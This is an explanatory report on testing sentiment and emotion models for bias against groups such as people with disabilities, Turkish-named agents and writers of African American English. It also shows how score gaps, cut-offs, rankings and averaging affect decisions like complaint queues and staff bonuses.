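They also built a test set of 1,920 sentences from ten templates, such as "I have a ___ friend." It has one list of clinical disability terms, such as "hearing loss" and "depression", and another of everyday terms, such as "deaf" and "blind". VADER, a tool that relies on a list of positive and negative words, scored sentences 0.25 lower with clinical terms but only 0.05 lower with everyday ones. TextBlob's scores did not change with clinical terms but fell by 0.21 with everyday ones. A tester who had used only the clinical list would have concluded that TextBlob was fair.

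Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested are biased against people with disabilities. The evidence is weaker for Google's tool, because its score fell more with ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "great" (0.05) than with clinical terms (0.04) or everyday ones (0.02). The finding is more convincing for the other tools, and it matters because they are ready-made products. In *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say*, Fetzer (2023) quotes Venkit's warning that organisations that outsource their AI "may unknowingly deploy biased models".

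In 2018, Díaz and colleagues found that several sentiment resources treated words for old age as negative and often treated words for youth as positive, according to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020). *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) tested two sentiment models for differences by gender, sexual orientation, religion, nationality, race, age and disability.

*BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write test sentences and ran them on 14 popular sentiment and emotion models. A model failed a test case if changing the group changed the label or moved the score by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the models failed about 21% of the cases on disability, 17% on religion, 17% on sexual orientation and 11% on age. Results varied widely between models. On religion, the best model failed 4% of cases and the worst failed 48%.

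These percentages don't show that religion is a bigger problem than age. A religion case can have four versions (Christian, Jewish, Muslim and Sikh) and an age case has at most three, so a religion case has more chances to fail. A failure also doesn't show which group the model scored more negatively. To find that out, a tester needs signed differences like those in the score gap formula.

### Language models as sentiment classifiers

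Three studies from 2025 ran counterfactual tests on prompted language models. Together they suggest that scores still differ between groups, but no longer in the pattern found in 2018.

Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, gave the 2018 corpus to four small open models and asked them to rate the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 100. All four gave slightly higher scores to sentences about women. The racial differences were mostly small. For anger, fear and sadness, ten of the twelve average differences were under two points, and their direction varied from model to model. On sadness, three of the four models gave lower scores to sentences with African American names, whereas 35 of 46 submissions had given them higher scores in 2018. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show that the 2018 pattern isn't universal.

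The largest of the twelve differences is a misleading average, because most of it came from one word out of ten. TinyLLaMA, the smallest model, rated anger 4.3 points lower for African American names than for European American ones. For "displeasing", its average rating was 44 with African American names and 80 with European American names. Without that word, the difference falls to less than one point.

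Kardkovács and colleagues also tested three small language models, and their results are a reason not to rely on the 2018 corpus. On its race pairs, the three models failed in 0.5% to 2.7% of cases, while the 14 conventional models failed in 2.5% to 30%. On two other sets of race pairs, one written by crowd workers and one by ChatGPT, two of the three language models failed in 18% to 26% of cases. The language models probably did better on the 2018 corpus partly because most of its sentences state the emotion outright. If a sentence says that Alonzo feels furious, his name is unlikely to change the score much. The corpus is also public, so some models may have seen it in training.

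*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) probably has the most realistic of the three tests. The researchers collected social media posts in nine Asian languages, removed one name or other cultural term from each, and had people label the sentiment of the remaining text. They then filled the gap with Asian and Western terms and prompted four larger open models to identify the sentiment. Because the posts have correct labels, the researchers could check which version a model got wrong, whereas a score gap alone would show only that the model scored the two versions differently.

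The direction of the errors depended on which company had made the model. Llama and Gemma, made by the American companies Meta and Google, tended to associate Western terms with negative sentiment. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, often associated Asian terms with positive sentiment, especially in Indian languages. The terms include food, drinks and football clubs as well as first names, so part of this pattern may not reflect bias about people. Still, a company that replaced one model with another could reverse the direction of bias in its application without noticing.

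The language models in these studies are all open, and newer models have since overtaken them. The results are good evidence that prompting a language model doesn't remove the problem, but they don't show how large the gaps are in the strongest systems of late 2026.

### How the test can mislead

The sentences in these tests are often unlike what customers write. According to Kardkovács and colleagues, the 8,640 sentences of the 2018 corpus contain only 135 different words. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls the corpus a "bias stress test rather than a demographic mirror". A company could reasonably use it to look for faults, but the size of the gap in scores between groups may well differ in the company's own messages.

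Having a language model write the sentences gives more variety but introduces new errors. In one of Kardkovács and colleagues' examples, a Christian child's Sunday school became a Muslim child's "Friday school", which as far as they know doesn't exist. Two of the researchers checked the cases by hand and removed 635, but some doubtful ones seem to have survived. In one pair listed among the published failures, a blind student makes "tactile" paintings and an autistic student makes "vibrant" ones. A model that scores the second sentence higher may be responding only to the word "vibrant".

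Even carefully written pairs of test sentences can differ in more than the group they mention. In German, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues usually compare "the conversation with the Turk" with "the conversation with him", because people rarely mention that someone belongs to the majority. This sounds more natural, but only one sentence mentions a nationality. If that sentence scores lower, the model might react the same way to any nationality, not just to Turks. A tester could check by adding a version about a Swede. The problem doesn't undermine the racial results as a whole, because the English and Spanish tests use names in both sentences of a pair.

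**Names.** First names avoid that problem but can suggest age, wealth or education as well as race. "Betsy" and "Roger", for example, suggest an older person than "Tia" does. The names in the Spanish test go back to a 2013 study by Salamanca and Pereira of the prestige and stigma attached to 60 first names, so a low score for one of them could reflect prejudice about migrants, class, or both.

Models may also react less to a name than to an explicit mention of the group. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4 ranked applicants for residency programmes. It favoured Black and Hispanic applicants in several specialties when the résumés stated their race, but much less so when only a surname hinted at it. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced nationalities with typical names in a set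 of questions designed to expose stereotypes. On questions where the text didn't reveal the right answer, GPT-4o's error rate with names was 68% of its rate with nationalities, and the smaller GPT-4o mini's was 76%. Neither experiment measured sentiment, but sentiment models could easily show the same pattern. The provider should test names because its customers mention agents by name. If it also wants to cover messages that say "your Turkish engineer", it needs a second test.

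The result can depend heavily on how the tester phrases the templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning. Across four tasks, the changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% fall to a 162% rise. Those extremes came from judging whether one sentence follows from another and filling in a missing word, not from sentiment analysis. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reached consistent conclusions with a wider set of models.

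Kardkovács and colleagues found the same weakness in sentiment models. One of their sentences describes a person who is immersed in coding and solves hard problems with ease. Changing "he" to "she" made no difference until they rearranged the sentence to begin with "Immersed in coding". Rewording and rearranging exposed about 58 failures per model beyond the roughly 118 from the original sentences. This is a strong reason to write several versions of each template, as *Bias Beyond English* also recommends, and to report how much the gap between groups varies across them. If the gap changes sign from one phrasing to the next, the tester has not found a consistent bias against either group.

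A test result showing no bias is weaker evidence than one showing bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that a model could show no bias on their tests and still harm people, because the tests don't cover every bias or every kind of text. A gap of zero between groups also doesn't show that the model is accurate, since a model that answered "neutral" to every message would have no gap.

Finally, as with slurs, the score sometimes should change with the group, and it isn't always clear that these tests exclude sentences where it should. Venkit and colleagues' clinical list includes "depression", which many people who live with it would agree is bad to have. A somewhat lower score for a sentence that mentions depression could therefore reflect the sentence correctly without insulting the person. This is much harder to argue for "I am a deaf student", which merely describes someone.

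Replacing a word can change what a sentence means, and this happens more often with real messages than with templates. A customer might write "Your engineer told me to go back to Turkey." If a tester replaces "Turkey" with "the main menu", the sentence becomes a remark about setting up a router. The two versions should get very different scores, and forcing the scores to be equal would make the model worse at recognising a complaint about racism.

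## Testing whether a model is less reliable for some groups

The broadband provider's model also tends to score complaints from second-language customers as neutral, and a counterfactual test can't detect this fault. A customer who writes "I am waiting since three weeks for the engineer" hasn't mentioned any group, so the tester has no name to swap. The tester could rewrite the message in standard English and score it again, but wouldn't know which score was right if the two differed.

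To find this fault, a tester collects real texts from each group, with a trusted label for each text, and counts the model's errors for each group. The same method works for groups of people being written about, using real texts that mention them. Kiritchenko and Mohammad expressly excluded differences in accuracy between groups of writers from their 2018 study. Their test sentences couldn't have revealed any, because they have no correct scores to compare with a model's answers.

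### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Accuracy is the share of texts that a model labels correctly. It counts all errors alike, so the tester should also calculate two error rates. The wrongly-negative rate is the share of positive texts that the model labels negative. The miss rate is the share of negative texts that it fails to label negative, so a complaint labeled neutral counts as a miss.

Suppose a tester has 100 positive and 100 negative texts from each of two groups, and the model makes 30 errors on each group's texts.

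| | Positive texts marked negative | Negative texts missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 15 of 100 (15%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Group B | 27 of 100 (27%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

The model marks group B's praise as negative almost twice as often as group A's, and it misses group A's complaints five times as often as group B's. A company that checked only accuracy would still conclude that the model works equally well for both groups.

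These errors also distort the totals. The model marks 100 of group A's texts negative, which happens to be the right number. It marks 124 of group B's texts negative (97 that are negative and 27 that are actually positive), so a chart would show group B as less happy even though both groups complained equally often.

Accuracy can also change when the mix of texts changes, even if the model stays the same. If group B had sent 180 complaints and 20 messages of praise, the same error rates would have produced about 11 errors instead of 30, for an accuracy of about 95%. The two error rates don't depend on the mix in this way, so they are safer for comparing groups that complain at different rates.

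These tests need a fair number of texts. With 100 positive texts per group, the 12-point difference in wrongly-negative rates has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 23 points, so the true difference could be very small. Four times as many texts would halve the interval's width.

A difference in average scores doesn't show whether a model makes more errors for one group. *Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (2025) compared the feedback that 474 students wrote on each other's work. On a scale from −1 to 1, feedback by non-native English speakers averaged 0.465 and feedback by native speakers averaged 0.413. The non-native speakers may have been kinder, or the model may have failed to detect their criticisms, and only labeled feedback could show which explanation is right.

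### African American English

The best evidence on writers is about African American English, which has its own consistent grammar. For example, it uses "be" for habitual actions, as in "I be out every Friday".

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of several emotion models with human labels for 875 tweets, taken from a set of 2.7 million posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. About half of the 875 were dense in features of the dialect. Three African American annotators fluent in it labelled the emotions in those tweets, and a larger mixed group labelled the rest.

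SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but still 2.8 times as often on tweets with many dialect features as on those with few. It also missed joy four times as often on tweets with many dialect features.

As in the 85% example, the problem doesn't show in the overall figures. Averaged across emotions, SpanEmo found 82% of the emotions present in the whole sample and 79% of those in the dialect tweets. Its detections were correct slightly more often for the dialect tweets, at 35% against 33%. A tester who looked only at these averages would probably have approved the model.

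The 60% figure depends partly on the low cut-off Dorn and colleagues chose. They counted an emotion as present if a model scored it at 0.05 or more, and a stricter cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms for everyone. But GPT-4o-mini named the emotions directly, without a cut-off, and its errors had the same pattern. The different sets of annotators are also unlikely to explain the gap, because the African American annotators generally marked more anger than the others, which should have reduced false alarms on the dialect tweets.

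Dorn and colleagues also ran several models on the full 2.7 million tweets and found more predicted anger in neighbourhoods with larger Black populations, with a median correlation of 0.27. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because most of those tweets have no labels and people in some neighbourhoods may have had more to be angry about.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested newer models on many more tweets, but had no correct labels to check their answers against. The researchers had a language model translate 17,479 tweets into standard American English, then asked six open models to label both versions as positive, negative or neutral. Gemma 3, the most consistent model, labeled the two versions differently for 15% of the tweets, and Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent, did so for 53%.

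Translation errors could have caused some of these changes. The researchers therefore had each translation turned back into African American English, and looked only at tweets where a model gave the original and the back-translation the same label and native speakers found the back-translation natural. The standard version still got a different label for 13% to 48% of these tweets. This is strong evidence that dialect affects the label, but it doesn't show how often the model mislabeled the African American English version rather than the standard one.

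One likely cause is a shortage of training text. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it disproportionately. Later stages of training may add to the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a language model's draft answers during training, matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on mainstream English. Neither result concerns sentiment directly, but developers who prompt a general language model for sentiment labels would inherit any misunderstanding it learned this way.

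### Second-language writers, age and speech

There is less evidence about people who write in a second language. The closest large test of sentiment models compares national varieties of English. In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, Britain and India, and had native speakers of each variety label them. Indian English is relevant because most of its speakers use at least one other language, though many have spoken English since childhood.

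The researchers fine-tuned nine models on each variety and measured performance with an F-score, which has a maximum of 1. The score combines the share of a model's positive or negative labels that are correct with the share of positive or negative texts that it finds. On Google reviews, the models averaged 0.94 for Australian English, 0.86 for British and 0.64 for Indian. The gap was smaller on Reddit comments, where they averaged 0.78 for both Australian and British English and 0.69 for Indian.

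A lack of fine-tuning examples doesn't explain the result on reviews, since the models had 1,648 Indian training reviews and only 946 Australian ones. The choice of model matters a lot, though. The best model, Mistral, averaged 0.91 across the three varieties, so its own gap must have been smaller than the 30-point average.

*Native Design Bias* (2024) compared language models' performance on prompts by native and non-native English speakers, and found that which group got better results depended on the task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did better for native speakers on a task about short stories. On a task that involved generating medical research articles, all the models did better for non-native speakers. A company therefore can't know whether its model is less reliable for second-language customers without testing it on their messages.

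Comparisons between languages are harder to interpret, because the texts, annotators and training data usually all change with the language. For instance, the prompted models that did poorly on neutral reviews in Karakaş and Şimşek's Turkish study might have done just as poorly in English. A shortage of training text could plausibly cause errors in many less widely used languages. To measure the difference in reliability between languages, a tester would need closely matched texts in each one, with labels checked by its speakers.

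*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* tested language models that detect depression in text derived from speech in English, Spanish and Dutch. The researchers balanced the data by age and sex, and found that age in particular affected how well the models performed. Detecting depression is a different task from scoring sentiment, but the result is a reason to test a sentiment model separately on text from older and younger customers.

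Transcripts can also contain errors. If the provider transcribes phone calls before scoring them, a speech recogniser that drops the "not" from "I'm not happy" turns a complaint into praise. Speech recognisers have made more mistakes for Black speakers than for white ones, so a sentiment model that was equally accurate for both groups on perfect transcripts could be less accurate on Black customers' calls. To catch this, the provider should have people label the sentiment of the recordings and compare those labels with the model's final scores.

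### Depression in Facebook posts

Collecting more training text from a group doesn't always solve the problem. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 people in the United States, half Black and half white, with similar ages and genders in each group. Participants filled in a standard depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts. The researchers trained models to predict the questionnaire scores from the posts, using similar amounts of text from each group.

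The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for their main set of models. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean the predictions were useless.

| | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on white users' posts | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Trained on Black users' posts | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The models did poorly for Black users whichever group's posts they were trained on. One reason is that familiar signs of depression appeared only in white users' posts. White users with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, while Black users used these words at about the same rate however depressed they were. Words of self-criticism and worthlessness followed the same pattern.

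Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in ways they didn't examine, such as tone of voice. Two published replies dispute this. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that Facebook posts are public and that Black users may have particular reasons to discuss their mental health elsewhere. Newer language models might also understand their posts better. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, objects that the study used weak models and leaves out important details. Wang also finds it odd that the model trained on Black users' posts worked better on white users, since models normally do best on text like their training data.

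That last result seems less odd if Black users' posts contain a weak sign of depression. A model could learn the sign from those posts and then do better on white users' posts, where it is stronger. If there had been no sign, the model should have learned nothing useful and failed on both groups. The 0.204 is therefore some evidence that depression does show in Black people's language. Both replies are right that better models or more private texts might reveal more of it.

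A model could label the emotion in every post correctly and still be a poor guide to who is depressed, so the study doesn't show that sentiment models misread Black users' posts. Anyone who uses sentiment scores as a sign of something else, such as depression or the risk that a customer will leave, needs trusted labels for that outcome, because sentiment labels wouldn't reveal the gap between groups.

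### Scores that swing

Without labels, a tester can still look for instability, where scores move a lot when they should stay the same. Suppose swapping Martin for Mehmet in four sentences changes the scores by 2, −2, 1 and −1. The average change is zero, so there is no score gap, but the average absolute change is 1.5 points. *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023) reports both figures for this reason, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report the variance of the differences as well as their mean.

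Instability is evidence of error because if two sentences deserve the same score but get different ones, at least one of the scores is wrong. If the scores are two points apart, the two errors must add up to at least two points. In this example, the model's scores are therefore wrong by at least 0.75 points per sentence on average, which we can calculate without labelling any sentences.

This doesn't yet show that the model is less reliable for one group, because some models change their answers after almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They also repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect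 models' medical decisions. Once they compared the effects with those of rewording, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

The same method did detect a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so comparing with rewording doesn't hide every bias. Tests of sentiment models should use the same control. If swapping names moves the scores no more than rewording does, the model is unreliable, but there is little reason to think the names are the cause.

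This affects how to read the dialect results for Llama 3.1 70B. The model gave the same label to the original tweet and its standard English version 47% of the time. When the second African American English version had to match as well, the figure fell to 28%. The model's labels clearly change even within the dialect, so dialect can't explain all of the 53% that changed with translation.

To test the 2023 claim that sentiment models are "less stable" for some groups, the provider could reword messages about Mehmet and messages about Martin in the same ways, then compare how much the scores change within each set. If they change more for Mehmet, the model is less stable when a text mentions him.

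### Real writers and invented ones

Some recent studies of language models ask a model to play a member of a group instead of using texts written by members, so they don't test whether the model is less reliable for that group.

In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotions without naming the emotion. They asked Llama 3.1 405B to identify the emotion in each scenario, using prompts such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". The model was less accurate when playing Black, female or low-income people than when playing white, male or high-income ones. When playing a physically disabled person, it wrongly answered "frustration" for 26.5% of all emotions.

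The scenarios were the same for every persona, so these differences can't come from how people in each group write. They suggest that the model has stereotypes about how a disabled person would interpret a situation. These stereotypes could affect a company that adds customer profiles to its prompts, but the company can't tell from these results whether the model would misread an email from a disabled customer.

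Asking a language model to write the test messages has a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-written texts in the dialect were likely to contain stereotypes but still scored as more positive than texts by people. Test complaints written by a model could therefore be unusually positive. Programs that convert standard English by rule avoid this, but Srirag and colleagues point out that, besides grammar, a variety of English has its own vocabulary, spelling and ways of being polite or rude, which such programs can miss.

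### When the labels are wrong

Even a test on real texts can fail if the annotators don't understand them. Suppose customers from northern England write 20 messages of praise containing phrases like "dead helpful". If annotators from elsewhere label all 20 as negative and the model does too, its measured accuracy on them is 100%. A better model that recognised the praise would appear to make 20 errors, so the company might choose the worse model.

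Dorn and colleagues found that, for joy, anger and disgust, the better models generally agreed more with annotators who didn't speak African American English than with those who did. Swearing seems to be part of the reason, since it influenced the models and these outside annotators more than it influenced the African American annotators. A test that relied on outside annotators would therefore probably have made the models look better than they are.

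A tester can have people inside and outside the group label the same sample, then look at where they disagree. The tester should also measure how much the members of each group agree with each other. Dorn and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For anger, kappa was 0.71 among the African American annotators and 0.50 among the others. The higher agreement makes it less likely that the African American annotators' anger labels were just noise, although three people can't represent everyone who uses the dialect.

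Another option is to use the writer's own rating. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) describes a dataset that labels each Google review with its star rating. This removes the risk that an annotator will misread the dialect. But a rating covers the whole experience, and a customer may give four stars and then write only about what went wrong.

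The size of the gap for Indian English may depend heavily on the choice of label. In a preliminary test with star ratings as labels, Srirag and colleagues trained a small model to separate two-star reviews from four-star ones. It scored 0.79 for Australian English, 0.81 for British and 0.76 for Indian, a much smaller difference than the one they later found with annotators' labels. The later test also used different models, so the labels may not explain the change. The annotators' labels for Indian English don't look unusually poor either. When a second annotator relabelled 50 texts from each variety, agreement was 0.65 for Indian English and 0.61 for Australian. Until someone tests the same models with both kinds of label, the 30-point gap is uncertain evidence of how badly sentiment models work for Indian writers.

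The broadband provider could combine these checks. It probably doesn't know which customers write in a second language, and guessing from mistakes in their messages would pick out only the least fluent. It could send customers a short survey asking for their first language and whether their message was a complaint. Not everyone will reply, so it should also have second-language speakers and native speakers label a few hundred messages from both groups of customers. If the two sets of labelers disagree mainly about second-language messages, the provider should settle those labels before calculating error rates, if possible by asking the customers what they meant.

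## Following a score into a decision

The tests described so far would tell the broadband provider how many points its model takes off messages that mention Turkish names and how often it misses complaints from second-language customers. Neither measurement shows who loses money or waits longer, because that depends on what the provider does with the scores. A small change in that procedure can make the same fault serious or harmless.

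### One complaint, step by step

Here is how the second-language fault could reach a customer who has waited three weeks for an engineer.

1. The customer writes "I am waiting since three weeks for the engineer."
2. The model returns a 3. A model that recognised the complaint would have returned a 2.
3. The decision rule sorts the morning's messages from lowest score to highest, with the oldest first among equal scores. Suppose there are 20 messages with a 1, 60 with a 2 and 120 with a 3. With a 2, the customer would be about 50th in the queue. With a 3, they are about 140th.
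4. A supervisor checks the first 30 messages for mistakes and never gets to this one.
5. The team answers 100 messages a day, so the customer hears nothing that day. More low-scoring messages arrive the next morning and go in front.
6. The customer gives up and changes provider. The company's records now contain a neutral message with no complaint attached, and a developer may later train a model on those records.

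Several changes could have limited the harm from the wrong score. If the team had answered 200 messages a day, the customer's reply would have been delayed by only a few hours. If the supervisor had checked a random 30 messages instead of the first 30, they might have caught the error. The provider can calculate the effect of the decision rule, but the supervisor's effect is harder to predict. The best evidence on it comes from experiments and records of real decisions.

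### Cut-offs

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' gap of 0.12 points could mean that twelve texts in a hundred lose one point, or that three fall from 5 to 1. Suppose a company follows up every message that scores 2 or lower. The three large drops would add three follow-ups per hundred messages, while the twelve small ones would add twelve if they were all from 3 to 2 and none if they were all from 5 to 4. The table shows how many extra messages per hundred score at or below each possible cut-off.

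| | 1 or lower | 2 or lower | 3 or lower | 4 or lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve fall from 5 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Twelve fall from 3 to 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Three fall from 5 to 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The total is 12 in every row, and this is no coincidence. Take a text with a score of 3. It is at or below two of the four cut-offs (3 and 4), and 5 − 3 = 2. The same works for any score x: the text is at or below exactly 5 − x of the cut-offs. Write F(k) for the share of texts that score k or lower. Averaging over all the texts gives

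average score = 5 − [F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + F(4)]

This is true for the texts that mention the privileged group (a) and for those that mention the minoritised group (b). Subtracting the second average from the first removes the 5s and leaves

score gap = Σ [F(k, b) − F(k, a)], for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

So the average gap is the sum of the differences at the four cut-offs. With a gap of 0.12, those differences add up to 12 texts per hundred. If they all have the same sign, the difference at any one cut-off is between 0 and 12. A company that flags 10% of messages about Martin could therefore flag anywhere from 10% to 22% of messages about Mehmet.

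Changing the name can raise some scores and lower others. If 20 messages in 100 fall from 3 to 2 and 8 rise from 4 to 5, the gap is still 0.12, but the company flags 20 extra messages. If 12 fall from 3 to 2 and 12 rise from 4 to 5, the gap is zero, but the company still flags 12 extra. A company that knows its cut-off should therefore use a table of paired scores to count the pairs that cross the cut-off downwards when the name changes, and subtract those that cross it upwards.

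Many models return a score between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible cut-offs. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for this case. The absolute difference between the two groups' shares above a randomly chosen cut-off equals, on average, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' scores. This is the smallest average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's.

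Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, applied this to sentiment. They had GPT-2, an early language model, write 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 about a friend who is an accountant, then scored them all with Google's sentiment tool. The texts about bakers scored as more positive, with a distance of 0.13, which means that at a randomly chosen cut-off the shares of positive texts would differ by 13 percentage points on average. The sentiment tool may have scored the texts correctly, since GPT-2 wrote different ones about the two jobs. Huang and colleagues prefer this measure to comparing the shares at one cut-off because a model's developer often doesn't know which cut-off its users will choose.

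Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, prove that the difference in average scores, divided by the length of the scale, is a lower bound on the average disparity over all cut-offs. A gap of 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 5 therefore means an average disparity of at least 0.12/4, or three percentage points. They also note that a dishonest developer could lower the measured bias by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups do equally well and squeezing the parts where they don't. This wouldn't change anyone's rank, or the decisions of a company that adjusted its cut-off to match. To solve this, they give more weight to cut-offs where many people score.

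### Rankings and scarce places

A ranking works like a cut-off whose position depends on how many places there are. If the provider gives an award to the top 1% of its agents, the cut-off is much higher than if it gives one to the top half, and the same small gap in scores has a different effect.

Suppose the scores of two groups of agents are normally distributed with the same spread, but a score gap lowers group B's average by 0.2 standard deviations. A cutoff that passes 10% of group A is 1.28 standard deviations above A's average. The same cutoff is 1.48 standard deviations above B's average, so only 6.9% of group B passes.

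| Share of group A that passes | Share of group B that passes | Ratio | Fewer passes per 1,000 in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 | 79 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 | 31 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 | 4 |

The ratio gets worse as the bar rises, because a bell curve thins out faster the further you go from the middle. But the number of people who lose out falls from 79 to 4 per 1,000. Which matters more depends on what the places are worth. Four missed awards may matter little if the award is a mug, but a lot if it is the usual route to becoming a manager.

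The choice of measure can also determine whether the company thinks it has a problem. The "four-fifths rule" in US guidelines from 1978 requires one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other's, according to *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020). The same model with the same gap meets this standard when half the agents pass but fails it when a tenth do.

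Scores for single messages aren't normally distributed, since they can take only five values and online reviews tend to cluster at 1 and 5. The calculation suits agents' averages better, because averages of many messages are roughly bell-shaped. Averages also vary less than single scores, so the same gap between groups has a larger effect. If agents' averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a gap of 0.12 is 0.4 standard deviations, and a cutoff that 10% of group A meets would exclude all but 4.6% of group B.

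### Noisy scores

A reliability gap can change outcomes even if both groups have the same average score. Suppose two teams of agents are equally good, and true performance within each team has a standard deviation of 0.8. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 for the first team and 0.9 for the second, perhaps because the second team's customers write in a dialect that the model handles badly. If the errors are independent of performance, the variances add, giving 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 for the first team and 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.45 for the second. The measured scores therefore have standard deviations of 1 and about 1.2.

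If both teams average 0 and the company penalises anyone who scores below −1.5, it penalises 6.7% of the first team and 10.6% of the second. A tester who compared only the average scores would find no difference between the teams.

If the company instead gives a bonus to everyone above 1.5, the second team does better, because 10.6% of its members qualify, compared with 6.7% of the first team's. Emelianov and colleagues show that this pattern is general under their assumptions. An organisation takes too many candidates from the group with noisier scores when it selects less than half of all candidates, and too few when it selects more than half. The two groups do equally well only when it selects exactly half.

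The second team as a whole gains little from the extra bonuses, since more of them go to the wrong people. Emelianov and colleagues prove that an employer in this position would get better people on average by selecting the same share of each group than by taking the highest scores overall, because high scores in the noisier group depend more on luck. The proof assumes that the scores have no consistent bias against either group and that the employer otherwise ignores group membership, so it doesn't settle what to do when a model's scores are both biased against a group and noisier for one group than the other.

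Less reliable scores can also be less spread out. The provider's model pulls second-language customers' complaints towards neutral. If it pulled their praise towards neutral as well, their scores might have the same average as everyone else's but a spread of perhaps 0.8. A rule that offered urgent help to anyone scoring below −1.5 would then reach 3.0% of them and 6.7% of other customers, even if both groups needed help equally often. To predict the effect of a reliability gap, a company needs to know whether the errors push scores away from neutral or towards it.

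### When a low score helps

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call a positive score gap a bias against the minoritised group. This convention is reasonable for a test without an application, but it assumes that a lower score is worse. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give the example of a customer support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. If a model causes this by rating the man's anger higher, the more negative score helps him and the woman has to wait.

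The company could reverse the effect by using the same scores to decide which callers to warn about their behaviour. The man would then be more likely to get an undeserved warning. Similarly, a model that underrates women's anger would harm women who need a quick answer but spare women warnings. We therefore can't tell from the model alone which sex it treats worse.

The two effects can happen together and fall on different people. For example, when the model underrates a message of praise, its writer gets a quicker reply and Mehmet's average falls. Moving one message up the queue moves others down, so customers whose messages the model scored correctly wait a little longer. This delay won't show up in any test of the model's scores, because those customers' scores are right.

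The man who gets through first may still not benefit overall. If the agent's screen labels him as furious, the agent may treat him warily, and an agent who sees such labels mostly on calls from men may come to expect trouble from them. Men are then answered sooner, while agents form an unflattering belief about them.

### What averaging removes

Averaging many scores reduces the effect of random errors but not of a consistent bias, so the bias becomes more likely to decide the outcome. Suppose Martin and Mehmet both deserve an average of 4.05 and need at least 4 for the bonus. Individual scores vary around each man's average with a standard deviation of one point, partly because customers differ and partly because the model makes random errors. The model also scores Mehmet's messages 0.12 points too low on average, so his expected average is 3.93.

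Random variation in an agent's average shrinks with the square root of the number of messages, but the 0.12 stays the same. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√25, or 0.2, over 25 messages and 0.05 over 400.

| Messages per agent | Random variation in the average | Martin's chance of a bonus | Mehmet's chance of a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 60% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 69% | 24% |
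| 400 | 0.05 | 84% | 8% |

With 25 messages, luck plays a large part for both men. With 400, Martin nearly always gets the bonus he deserves and Mehmet almost never does. Collecting more messages therefore makes the scheme fairer to Martin but less fair to Mehmet, although a manager might reasonably expect it to be fairer overall.

The monthly report is different because its average covers everyone. If 2% of messages mention an agent with a Turkish name, a gap of 0.12 on those messages lowers the overall average by only 0.0024 points. That is too little to affect any decision based on the overall average, but the errors haven't cancelled out and would reappear if the analyst broke the average down by agent.

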